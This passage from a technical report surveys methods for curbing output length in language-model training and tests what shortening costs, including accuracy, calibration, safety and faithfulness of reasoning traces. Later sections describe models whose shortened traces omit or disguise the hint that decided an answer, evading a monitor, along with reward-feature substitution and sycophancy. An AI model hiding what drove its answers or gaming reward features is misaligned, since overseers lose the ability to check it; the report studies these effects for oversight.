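reward model: minimize preference loss + |correlation between reward and predicted reward|

The preference loss is the usual penalty for ranking answers differently from the raters. The reward model therefore has to keep matching their choices while its scores become harder to predict from length.

The researchers used the corrected reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained a Qwen model on them with DPO. Its answers averaged 174 tokens, and its length-controlled win rate over the starting model was 62.2%. With labels from the ordinary reward model, the figures were 254 tokens and 58.6%. With a fixed penalty per token, they were 227 tokens and 57.7%.

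FiMi-RM suits a team that can retrain its reward model and finds a curved relation between length and reward. The curve may not bend at 100 tokens in other work, because that figure comes from short chatbot answers. The method also treats any link between length and reward as bias, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer a more detailed answer.

### Letting the question decide how much length counts

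Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep part of the link between length and reward. They argue that a request to explain something simply deserves a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model, ALBM, produces a quality score, a length score, and a weight that depends only on the prompt:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

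Training pushes the length score to follow the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to it. The model learns the weight from the raters' choices. In this invented example, the short answer has slightly better quality:

| | Quality score | Length score | Reward with weight 0.1 | Reward with weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Long answer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.72 |

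The short answer wins if the prompt asks for a fact, and the long one wins if it asks for an explanation.

The next table compares ordinary reward models with ones corrected by FiMi-RM or ALBM. Length bias is the difference between the two accuracies, the measure Zou and colleagues used for judge models. The last column gives the average length of answers from models trained with each reward model.

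| Method and base model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | Length bias in points | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiMi-RM, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% → 73.6% | 56.9% → 65.7% | 23.8 → 7.9 | 254 → 174 |
| FiMi-RM, Gemma2-9B | 80.9% → 69.1% | 47.6% → 66.4% | 33.2 → 2.7 | 267 → 189 |
| ALBM, Vicuna-7B | 80.6% → 69.5% | 35.8% → 53.5% | 44.7 → 16.1 | 261 → 228 |

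After correction, all three models agreed with raters less often when the raters chose the longer answer and more often when they chose the shorter one. Overall accuracy changed by a point or less. The rows don't show which method is better, because the training data and base models differ.

Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with two earlier methods on the same data. Balancing the preference data, which Singhal and colleagues had also tried, cut the average answer length to 125, below the starting model's 198. ODIN, which has a reward model score quality and length separately and keeps only the quality score, brought the average to 206. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on the ordinary reward. ALBM won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and balancing won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers can't explain ALBM's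 lead, since ALBM's answers were shorter than the ones they were compared with, but it may have hurt the other two methods' results.

ALBM is worth trying when an earlier correction has made answers to open questions too thin. Its weakness is that it learns the weights from the same raters whose length bias caused the problem. If they favour padded answers to medical questions, the reward model can learn to score longer answers to those questions higher.

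### Correcting a reward model without retraining it

Current reward models may be biased against length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of about the same length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

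All five failed this test. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove any preference for verbose answers, and apparently overcorrected. Adding a length penalty to one of these newer reward models would strengthen its bias toward short answers, so a team should check whether its reward model favors long or short answers before choosing a correction.

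Fein and colleagues correct either bias inside the finished reward model. Before it computes a score, the model represents each answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers find the direction in which padded and concise answers differ, then remove it:

direction = average list for padded answers − average list for concise answers, scaled to length 1

corrected list = original list − (original list · direction) × direction

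The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In an example with only two numbers per list, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an answer's list is (2, 1), the product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 times the direction from the answer's list gives the corrected list, (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6), which the reward model scores instead of the original.

The correction narrowed the gaps between padded and concise solutions without making the reward models less accurate on the unpadded ones. But in one model, the overall correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. This could happen if the correction removed a penalty on length, but a team should also check ordinary answers. The method is a good first choice for a team that can run the reward model on its own computers but lacks the data or time to retrain it.

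Removing a length bias can also expose a different one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several features that correlate with quality, so correcting for one redirects training towards the others. If headings and lists also raise the score, a model that no longer gains from length may use more of them. After removing a length bias, a team should track formatting and the number of claims as well as length.

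### Length terms in reasoning training

Reasoning training has no reward model to fix. If outputs grow because the algorithm divides each output's loss by its length, a team should first try a corrected formula such as Dr. GRPO. If the outputs are still longer than accuracy requires, the team can change the reward. Three methods from 2025 do this in different ways.

ThinkPrune, by Hou and colleagues, uses a hard cutoff. An attempt that hasn't finished by the limit earns nothing:

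reward = 1 if the answer is correct and the attempt ends within the limit, otherwise 0

L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, puts a target length in the prompt and takes away reward for missing it in either direction:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |tokens − target|

Correctness is 1 or 0. A second version of L1 treats the stated number as a maximum:

reward = correctness × (0.5 + 0.0003 × (maximum − tokens)), kept between 0 and 1

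The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi k1.5 with a reward that depends on the other attempts at the same problem:

length score = 0.5 − (tokens − shortest attempt) ÷ (longest attempt − shortest attempt)

reward = correctness + weight × length score

For wrong attempts, any length score above zero counts as zero, so a wrong attempt never earns a bonus for being short. If all attempts have the same length, they all get a length score of zero.

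Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem. The limit, target and maximum are all 3,000 tokens, and the weight in the Kimi formula is 1.

| Attempt | Tokens | ThinkPrune | L1, target | L1, maximum | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |

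For the longer correct attempt, the Kimi length score is 0.5 − 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = −0.25, which leaves a reward of 0.75.

ThinkPrune gives an attempt that exceeds the token limit the same reward as a wrong one. If a problem needs 4,000 tokens and the limit is lower, every attempt at it scores zero and the model learns nothing from it. Hou and colleagues therefore tighten the limit in stages, for example from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on AIME 2024, while accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. A hard cutoff is the easiest of these methods to add, and it suits a team whose problems are of similar difficulty.

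The target version of L1 gives the two correct attempts the same reward, because each misses the target by 1,000 tokens. It can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct attempt of 500 tokens gets 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, while a wrong attempt of exactly 4,000 tokens gets 0. The maximum version can't do this, because a wrong attempt always gets 0 and a correct one never gets less. Aggarwal and Welleck's model missed the requested lengths by only about 3% on average on mathematics problems. L1 makes most sense when the people using the model need to set a different length for each request, and for most of them a maximum is more useful than a target.

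The Kimi reward needs no length limit, so it adapts to each problem's difficulty. But it keeps favoring shorter attempts, however short they already are. If a model makes three correct attempts of 200, 210 and 220 tokens, their length scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the same as for attempts of 2,000, 2,100 and 2,200. The Kimi team found that the penalty could slow learning early on, so it trained without one at first. A version of the model given extra training to shorten its outputs solved 60.8% of AIME 2024 problems with an average of 3,272 tokens. That training also lowered the maximum output length, so the result can't be credited to the penalty alone. The method suits problems of widely varying difficulty, provided that the team using it decides in advance when to stop.

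None of these rewards is guaranteed to shorten the delivered answer. A model can meet a limit on the whole attempt by cutting its reasoning trace and leaving a long answer unchanged. The length term should count the answer's tokens, or the changed lines in a patch, if the aim is to save a reviewer's time, and all tokens in the attempt if the aim is to save computing.

### Setting a price for length in checklist training

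With a checklist, a length term can work as a price for each extra token. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about recordings. A judge model checked each reasoning trace against a list of criteria. Longer traces could meet more of them, so the researchers added a term that falls steadily with length:

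reward = correctness and format + γ × checklist score + δ × (1 − tokens in trace ÷ L)

The constants γ and δ set how much each part counts, and L is a reference length. Adding text to meet one more criterion raises the reward only if

γ × weight of the criterion > δ × extra tokens ÷ L

If γ and δ are both 1 and L is 1,000, a criterion that carries 5% of the checklist's weight justifies up to 50 extra tokens, and one that carries 20% justifies up to 200. A team can decide how many tokens a minor point should take, then set δ so that exceeding that number lowers the reward.

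Trace length stabilized during training, and the trained model scored 65.9% on one set of spoken-language questions, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from. Most of the method concerns the checklist, so the gain isn't evidence that the length term raised accuracy. The term also applies only to traces. In medical checklist training, where the problem is the length of the answer, a team would have to count the answer's tokens instead. It should also revise the checklist if most of the weight rewards added content, because otherwise the length term has to counteract most of the criteria.

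### Instructions and settings

Instructions are the easiest method to test, and they can work well, as they did when Zhu, Lim and Kan asked models to preserve existing code. A general request for brevity is less reliable because it doesn't specify what to leave out.

Tabbit, in a summary of vendors' prompting advice, lists "be concise" among the instructions that now reduce quality and use extra tokens. OpenAI is milder in the current wording of *Using GPT-5.6*, which says that GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise than GPT-5.5 by default, so a general brevity instruction may be unnecessary and can make some answers too brief. OpenAI still advises keeping the instruction where it reliably produces the right output. A team that changes models should therefore run the same tasks with and without the instruction.

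For a short answer, OpenAI recommends telling the model what it must keep (required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps) and what to cut first (introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background). One of the sample prompts also asks for the evidence needed to support the conclusion, which a word limit would not protect. OpenAI gives no figures for how well this approach works. It reports that shorter system prompts cut total tokens by 41% to 66% in some internal coding tests, but that total can include the prompt and intermediate work, so it doesn't show that people had less to read.

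Some models also have a setting for answer length. In OpenAI's API, it is called `text.verbosity` and can be low, medium or high. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, medium is the default, and low produces more concise answers on GPT-5.5 than it did on GPT-5.4. The same setting can therefore produce answers of a different length after an upgrade. The setting is most useful as a default for a whole product, with added instructions for tasks that need more or less detail.

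The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI advises treating the length of the final answer as separate from the quality of the reasoning, so a team that wants shorter answers should lower the verbosity setting before the effort setting. Lower effort saves time and tokens, but the YapBench results suggest that it can make answers either longer or shorter.

Defaults can also change direction between generations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, formatted responses. It suggests asking for clear, concise paragraphs and forbidding closing summaries, so an instruction that had become unnecessary with GPT-5.6 may be useful again. Astra may also run broader tests than a small coding task requires. The guide offers a prompt that tells the model not to write tests for minor, reversible changes if the tests would only mirror the code. That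 limit is sensible, but banning all extra tests would be a mistake, since the agents' tests in the study by Goel and colleagues caught 68% of planted bugs.

A product can also show a short answer first and put the detail behind a link or button. Suppose a 450-word reply becomes a 90-word answer with 360 words of detail, and one reader in five opens the detail. People then read 90 + 0.2 × 360 = 162 words on average. This works well for someone who only wants to know why a backup ran twice.

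Hiding detail behind a button works for someone who has to approve the reply only if the hidden part contains no new claims, because a reviewer who reads only the short answer still approves the whole reply. The two log lines that settle the question should therefore stay beside the answer, while the full log, the explanation of Universal Time and other background can be hidden. Any possible problem with invoices should appear in the visible part as a separate matter to check, or be left out of the reply.

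### Matching the method to the cause

A team can identify most of the causes in this table with the tests described for raters, checklists and reasoning training. The table lists the method to try first for each cause, and a team with more than one cause will need more than one method.

| Diagnosed cause | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Example answers used in fine-tuning are too long | Replace or shorten the examples |
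| The reward model scores padded answers higher, and the team can retrain it | Pairs that separate length from content, or FiMi-RM if good rewrites are hard to produce |
| The reward model has a length bias in either direction, and the team can't retrain it | Removal of the length direction, as in *One Bias After Another* |
| An earlier correction has made answers to open questions too short | ALBM |
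| The model ignores lengths that users ask for | The method of Cai and colleagues, or L1 for reasoning models |
| A checklist rewards material that nobody requested | Less weight on added content, then a price per token |
| Failed reasoning attempts grow because the algorithm divides by length | A corrected formula such as Dr. GRPO |
| Reasoning gets longer without becoming more accurate | A hard cutoff for problems of similar difficulty, or the Kimi reward for mixed ones |
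| The team can't train the model | Instructions on what to keep and cut, then the verbosity setting |

### Signs of failure during training

A length term can push a model towards near-empty answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which length penalties that were always on caused reasoning outputs to collapse. The arithmetic of GRPO shows one way this can happen. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are wrong and have 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. Without a length term, the model would learn nothing from them. With the term used by Yu and colleagues and L set to 5,000, they earn δ times 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. If nothing else separates them, GRPO gives

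advantages = 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26

On problems the model can't solve, the constant δ cancels in the division by the standard deviation, so the push towards the shortest wrong attempt is equally strong whether δ is 1 or 0.01. The model therefore learns to give up quickly on these problems, and making the penalty smaller doesn't help. Rewarding brevity only in correct attempts, as the maximum version of L1 does, avoids this. So does leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as long as the penalty is small.

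The average length may hide the start of a collapse, because outputs on easy problems can look normal while the model stops attempting hard ones. A team should plot the shortest tenth of outputs separately, along with the share of outputs that contain no usable answer and the accuracy at each level of difficulty. Another warning sign is a total reward that keeps rising while the reward without the length term falls. With a hard cutoff, the team should also track the share of attempts that reach the limit. If that share stays high after the first few hundred steps, the limit is probably too tight.

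Outputs can also start growing again once the team removes the length penalty, because the penalty offsets the incentive to write more without removing it. If each extra point on a checklist still earns reward, further training will favour longer answers, and only the token limit will stop the growth. Repairing the reward model avoids this if the repair removes the incentive.

Before relying on a length-controlled model, a team can test whether its outputs will grow longer again without the length term. It copies a checkpoint, trains the copy briefly without the term, and compares the two. If the copy's outputs lengthen and its accuracy doesn't improve, the original cause is still there, and the team should keep the term or fix the reward. If accuracy rises with length, the term was probably cutting useful work. Length doesn't show every kind of damage, so the team should also test whichever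 version it plans to use for lost accuracy and missing evidence.

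## Testing what shorter outputs have lost

A benchmark measures only what its questions test, so a model can keep its old score while its shorter outputs get worse. Suppose an office manager asks why the backup failed on 1 November, when it actually ran twice. A model told to answer in a few words may reply "Because the clocks went back", which correctly explains the second run but leaves the manager believing that a backup is missing. A benchmark whose questions all have true premises would miss this problem.

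*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 leading models of the time on questions drawn partly from satire and misleading forum posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if a certain party won the elections. The story was not factual, so a good reply had to reject the premise. The researchers compared neutral instructions with instructions to be brief, such as "Answer the question briefly". When told to be brief, models were up to 20% worse at resisting misinformation, and the difference was statistically significant for 11 of the 17. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves out the explanation needed to reject a false claim. Newer models may do better, but a team can easily repeat the test on its own model.

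### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Training with a length penalty can also do damage that a familiar benchmark misses. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on general chat prompts, using GRPO and a fixed penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. The experiment used three values of λ, with four training runs for each. The runs with λ = 0 had no penalty, so comparing the others with them separates the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training.

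The researchers then gave the trained models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection. The models only had to pick a letter for the MMLU questions, but for TriviaQA they had to write their own answer and state the probability that it was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
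| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by only 17%. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell; confidence rose by only 4 points. The AUC also fell, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to which answers to trust.

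The size of the damage is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy on open questions is 29% to 52% at λ = 8, and the losses at λ = 4 were too small to establish with four runs. The researchers used one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Their explanation is that reward models tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones. Hedges also add tokens, so a length penalty further favors answers without them. They call this shift to another feature "reward bias substitution". They did not test whether confidence had more influence on the reward after the penalty. Their explanation also accounts for the higher confidence better than for the increase in wrong answers.

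### Why scores on a fixed set of answers can't reveal the problem

Researchers have proved that no score calculated from a fixed collection of answers can reliably tell a successful correction to a reward model from a harmful one, even if the team making the correction knows the true quality of every answer. This limits the usual check, in which a correction seems to have worked if the reward model's scores on such a collection still match the raters' choices and no longer follow length.

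The proof uses a simplified reward model that adds up an answer's length, its confidence and its real quality. The team removes the length part. In the test collection the three features are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. But training works on the answers that the starting model writes, and there the features may be related. In this setting, removing the reward for length changes the trained model's average on another feature as follows:

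change in feature = −(covariance of length and that feature in the starting model's answers) ÷ β

Covariance is positive if the two rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. The next table shows the proof adapted to four invented starting models, with β, the strength of the KL penalty, set to 1.

| In the starting model's answers | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
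|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are worse | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Longer answers are worse and less confident | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Longer answers are slightly better and less confident | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Longer answers are better | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The first correction succeeds. The second improves quality but also makes the model more confident, the third makes it more confident and slightly worse, and the fourth removes something useful. Every row uses the same reward model and test collection, so any score calculated from them is also the same. This result holds only if the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them, a team can estimate the changes by reweighting the answers, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

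The researchers also found this problem in a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. The researchers had a small model write 64 answers to each prompt and had each of five reward models pick the best. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On grade-school mathematics, the correction lowered the share of one reward model's picks that were correct from 71.5% to 67.9%.

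Fein and colleagues' method of removing the length direction did better, reducing the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improving the length-controlled win rate for four. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed the method, so a test by another group would be useful.

The remedy is to apply the corrected reward to a model and test its outputs. This can be done with a short training run or by picking the best of many answers, which takes less compute. The researchers recommend measuring accuracy together with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also recommend at least two starting models from different families, since the table shows how much the results can depend on the starting model. They surveyed 30 published works on reward bias, and none reported enough to rule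 out a shift to another feature.

The list includes sycophancy because it can be related to length. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment. Even if the tests find no losses, shorter outputs may have lost something that the team did not measure.

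### A brevity instruction that passed its tests

A sentence in a prompt can also do damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt. The limits were 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which the agent runs a program or opens a file) and 100 words for final responses "unless the task requires more detail".

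Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it ran. It released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

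The drop is small, and Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. The complaints are weak evidence about the instruction, because in March Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort and introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions. The case still shows that a brevity instruction can pass several weeks of testing and fail a test the team hadn't included.

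The limit on text between tool calls may have done more harm than the limit on the final response, though Anthropic doesn't separate their effects. An agent's earlier text stays in its context, where it can guide later steps. The bug suggests this matters, since the agent became forgetful and repetitive when it lost its earlier reasoning. A team that wants a shorter report can limit the final message first and leave the intermediate notes alone.

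Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will also wait longer before releasing changes that might reduce the quality of the work, and will roll them out gradually.

### Safety after shortening the reasoning

Most studies of shorter reasoning traces report accuracy and tokens saved. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, also tested safety, the ability to recognize unanswerable questions, and accuracy in 29 languages. Their widest comparison used Qwen3-8B. L1 here is the version trained to hit a target length. The last row shows a form of DPO that the researchers designed to shorten traces while protecting safety and reliability.

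| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognized | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| The researchers' DPO | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

L1 improved two of the four measures, so a team that tested only those would have missed the loss of safety. The pattern also differs between models, so a team can't assume that a method is safe for its own model just because it was safe for another. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 hardly affected the handling of harmful requests but lowered the recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%.

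These comparisons don't isolate the effect of length. L1 adds further training on mathematics, and the researchers did not train a version on the same problems without a length term. Their DPO appears to do less harm partly because it shortened outputs less. Their efficiency scores imply a reduction of about 6% on the harmful requests, compared with about 19% for L1.

Those efficiency scores also show how a combined number can hide a loss. Zeng and colleagues calculate

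score = (new result ÷ old result)² × √(old length ÷ new length)

and treat anything above 1 as a net benefit. One shortened 32-billion-parameter model handled 54.2% of harmful requests safely, down from 64.2%. Its outputs were about half as long, so its score was 1.02. A company that has to prevent harmful answers would hardly call that an improvement. Zeng and colleagues report each dimension separately, but even a separate score can let saved tokens pay for lost safety, so a team should look at the original percentages as well.

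### What a shorter trace still reveals

A shorter reasoning trace may leave out what led to an answer. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because some measure faithfulness and others measure monitorability. Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects what determines the model's answers. Monitorability is how well someone who reads only the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as sycophancy.

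Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured both. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using ThinkPrune, L1 and the Kimi reward. They ran the L1 models with three token budgets, which gave 15 settings to compare with the original models.

To measure faithfulness, they showed a predictor model a question and the tested model's answer. The predictor then had to guess how the tested model would answer a similar question, first without the trace and then with it. For example, the first question might describe a patient and the second a patient who differs only in genetic risk of diabetes. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

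faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) ÷ (1 − accuracy without trace)

For the original Olmo 3 model, traces raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible improvement (13.7 ÷ 35.8). After L1 training with the middle budget, traces raised accuracy from 65.0% to 72.4%, only 21% of the possible improvement.

Faithfulness was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the models answered less consistently. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, even a perfect explanation can't predict every answer. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in trace length (0.46). The Kimi reward cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, but faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

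The diabetes questions show how this can mislead a reader. The original Olmo 3 model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the middle budget, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for those patients, about half for patients with prediabetic levels, and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, which matters even to users who never see a trace, but its traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

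The comparison is with the original models, as it was for L1 in the safety tests, so some of the lost consistency could come from the extra mathematics training rather than the pressure to be brief.

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added text that might influence the answer to a question, and a monitor had to judge from the trace whether it had. The sycophancy test added information about the user's views. The medical test added a sentence supporting a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it was correct. The score combines how often the monitor detects a real influence with how often it correctly reports none. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that gives the same verdict every time scores 0.

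Shortening the traces mostly preserved monitorability. On sycophancy, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original model, even with traces up to 70% shorter. On the medical questions, most losses were 0.1 or less, but L1 with the smallest budget lowered scores by more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Its traces still often mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as agreeing with the model's own clinical argument. This happened in 37% of the answers that followed the suggestion, up from 11%. Qwen3-8B's shortened traces more often omitted the suggestion.

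Guan and colleagues, who devised this monitorability score, link longer traces to better monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). But short traces can still be easy to monitor. In the medical test, Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune scored 0.83, while Olmo 3 with the smallest L1 budget scored 0.49 despite writing longer traces. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. A team should therefore compare a shortened model's traces with those of its earlier version, not with a fixed minimum length.

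Another experiment with Qwen3-4B found that a length penalty made traces more faithful. The researchers penalized length only in correct answers to mathematics problems. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed the model's answer, they counted the trace as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason. The share of faithful traces rose as training shortened the model's mathematics traces, and two other small models showed the same pattern. At the same length, the trained model's traces were still more likely to give the hint as a reason, so shorter traces did not explain all of the rise.

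This experiment measured something closer to what this report calls monitorability, because it tested whether a trace revealed a known influence. So it doesn't contradict the finding that traces became less useful for predicting a model's answers to other questions. It does conflict with the loss on the medical questions, and the amount of shortening doesn't explain the conflict, since the researchers cut Qwen3-4B's output to as little as about 15% of its original length. The kind of hint may matter, because a model can easily turn a remark about what doctors usually diagnose into part of a medical argument, while a professor's opinion is harder to disguise. The count also ignored false alarms, which the other score includes.

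The definition of faithfulness matters as well. A model may write "the professor thinks it is B, but I should work it out myself", which mentions the hint without acknowledging that the hint decided the answer. An earlier study that counted any mention of the hint as faithful found that a length penalty lowered faithfulness. A team should therefore decide what a trace must include to count as faithful before comparing two models.

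The same length-penalized model also took shortcuts when asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one mistake. The original model was right 94% of the time, usually after checking every word. The penalized model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. The usual benchmark, a mathematics competition, did not reveal this problem because the model's accuracy there had not fallen.

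### Whether a weaker reader can follow the trace

A trace can mention everything that influenced the answer and still skip steps that the reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this with traces from 12 reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave the opening part of a correct trace to a much weaker model, which had to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts and averaged the weaker model's accuracy across these lengths, a measure they call transfer utility.

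Concise traces often helped the weaker models least. Magistral Small tied for the second-shortest traces and ranked last in how much its traces helped. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems and had the fourth-shortest traces, but it ranked eleventh. The two models whose traces helped most, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenReasoning-32B, were among the three with the longest traces. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 3 12B, which wrote the shortest traces but ranked seventh.

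Longer traces have an advantage in this test, because a tenth of a long trace contains more text than a tenth of a short one. The ranking stayed fairly similar when the researchers adjusted for length (a correlation of 0.73), so length doesn't fully explain the ranking.

To test whether these traces were also easier to check, Roytburg and colleagues had a larger model insert a wrong answer into a trace and carry it through to the conclusion, keeping the length within 15% of the original. A weak model then judged whether each trace was correct. On mathematics, its error flags were more reliable for models with higher transfer utility (correlation 0.90). On science questions, the relation disappeared after adjustment for length, probably because the weak model lacked the facts it needed to judge the working, however detailed it was.

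The study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show that shortening one model's traces would make them harder to check. It also had no human readers, and fatigue may make long traces harder for people than for models. Tests of whether a shorter trace still helps the people who have to check it should therefore include those people.

### A test list for shortened outputs

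A team should compare three versions of its model: the original, the one trained to write shorter outputs, and one given the same extra training without the length term. Comparing the last two shows whether the length term, rather than the extra training, caused a loss. If the team changed only an instruction, it can compare the same model with and without that instruction.

The team should decide in advance how large a loss it will accept on each test and use enough questions to detect it. With 200 questions per version, chance can produce a difference of about ten percentage points in accuracy, or somewhat less if both versions answer the same questions. A test of that size is far too imprecise to detect a loss as small as the one Anthropic reported. The team should also keep each test's results separate, so that an improvement on one can't hide a loss on another.

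1. Test accuracy on open questions from real use, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Include questions with false premises and questions that the supplied documents can't answer. Report these results separately from multiple-choice scores.

2. Ask the model how likely each answer is to be right, and compare its average confidence with its accuracy. Check also whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. If users will see only the wording, ask raters how certain each answer sounds, because a model may drop "probably" from its answers without changing the number it gives when asked.

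3. Look for omitted caveats. Before reading the outputs, someone who knows the task should list the warnings and conditions that would change what the reader does. A reply that says either backup copy can go, for instance, should tell the manager to check first that the other one opens. Count how many of the listed caveats each version includes, and ignore general disclaimers that apply to any answer.

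4. Ask each question ten times and record the share of attempts that give the most common answer. Then change one relevant detail and see whether the answer changes when it should. Judge consistency together with accuracy, since a model can also be consistently wrong. If anyone relies on the traces, check whether they give the real reason for an answer when a hint has changed it.

5. Measure how well reviewers detect errors. Run the planted-error test on the original and shortened outputs, and compare the false acceptance and false rejection rates. A weak model can do a cheap first check, but the final test needs the people who will approve the work. If they accept more wrong outputs after the shortening, restore the evidence that helped them find the mistakes, even if the output gets longer again.

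## Deciding whether concision should be a training target

A company may want shorter outputs simply because they cost less to produce. Making concision a training target for the sake of oversight needs a different justification: people should find more of the model's mistakes, or find them sooner. The argument has four premises:

1. Training adds length that the task doesn't need.
2. The extra length costs reviewers time or accuracy.
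3. Training can remove it without removing what reviewers need to check the output.
4. No cheaper remedy works as well.

All four have to hold for the same model and the same kind of output.

### How well the premises hold up

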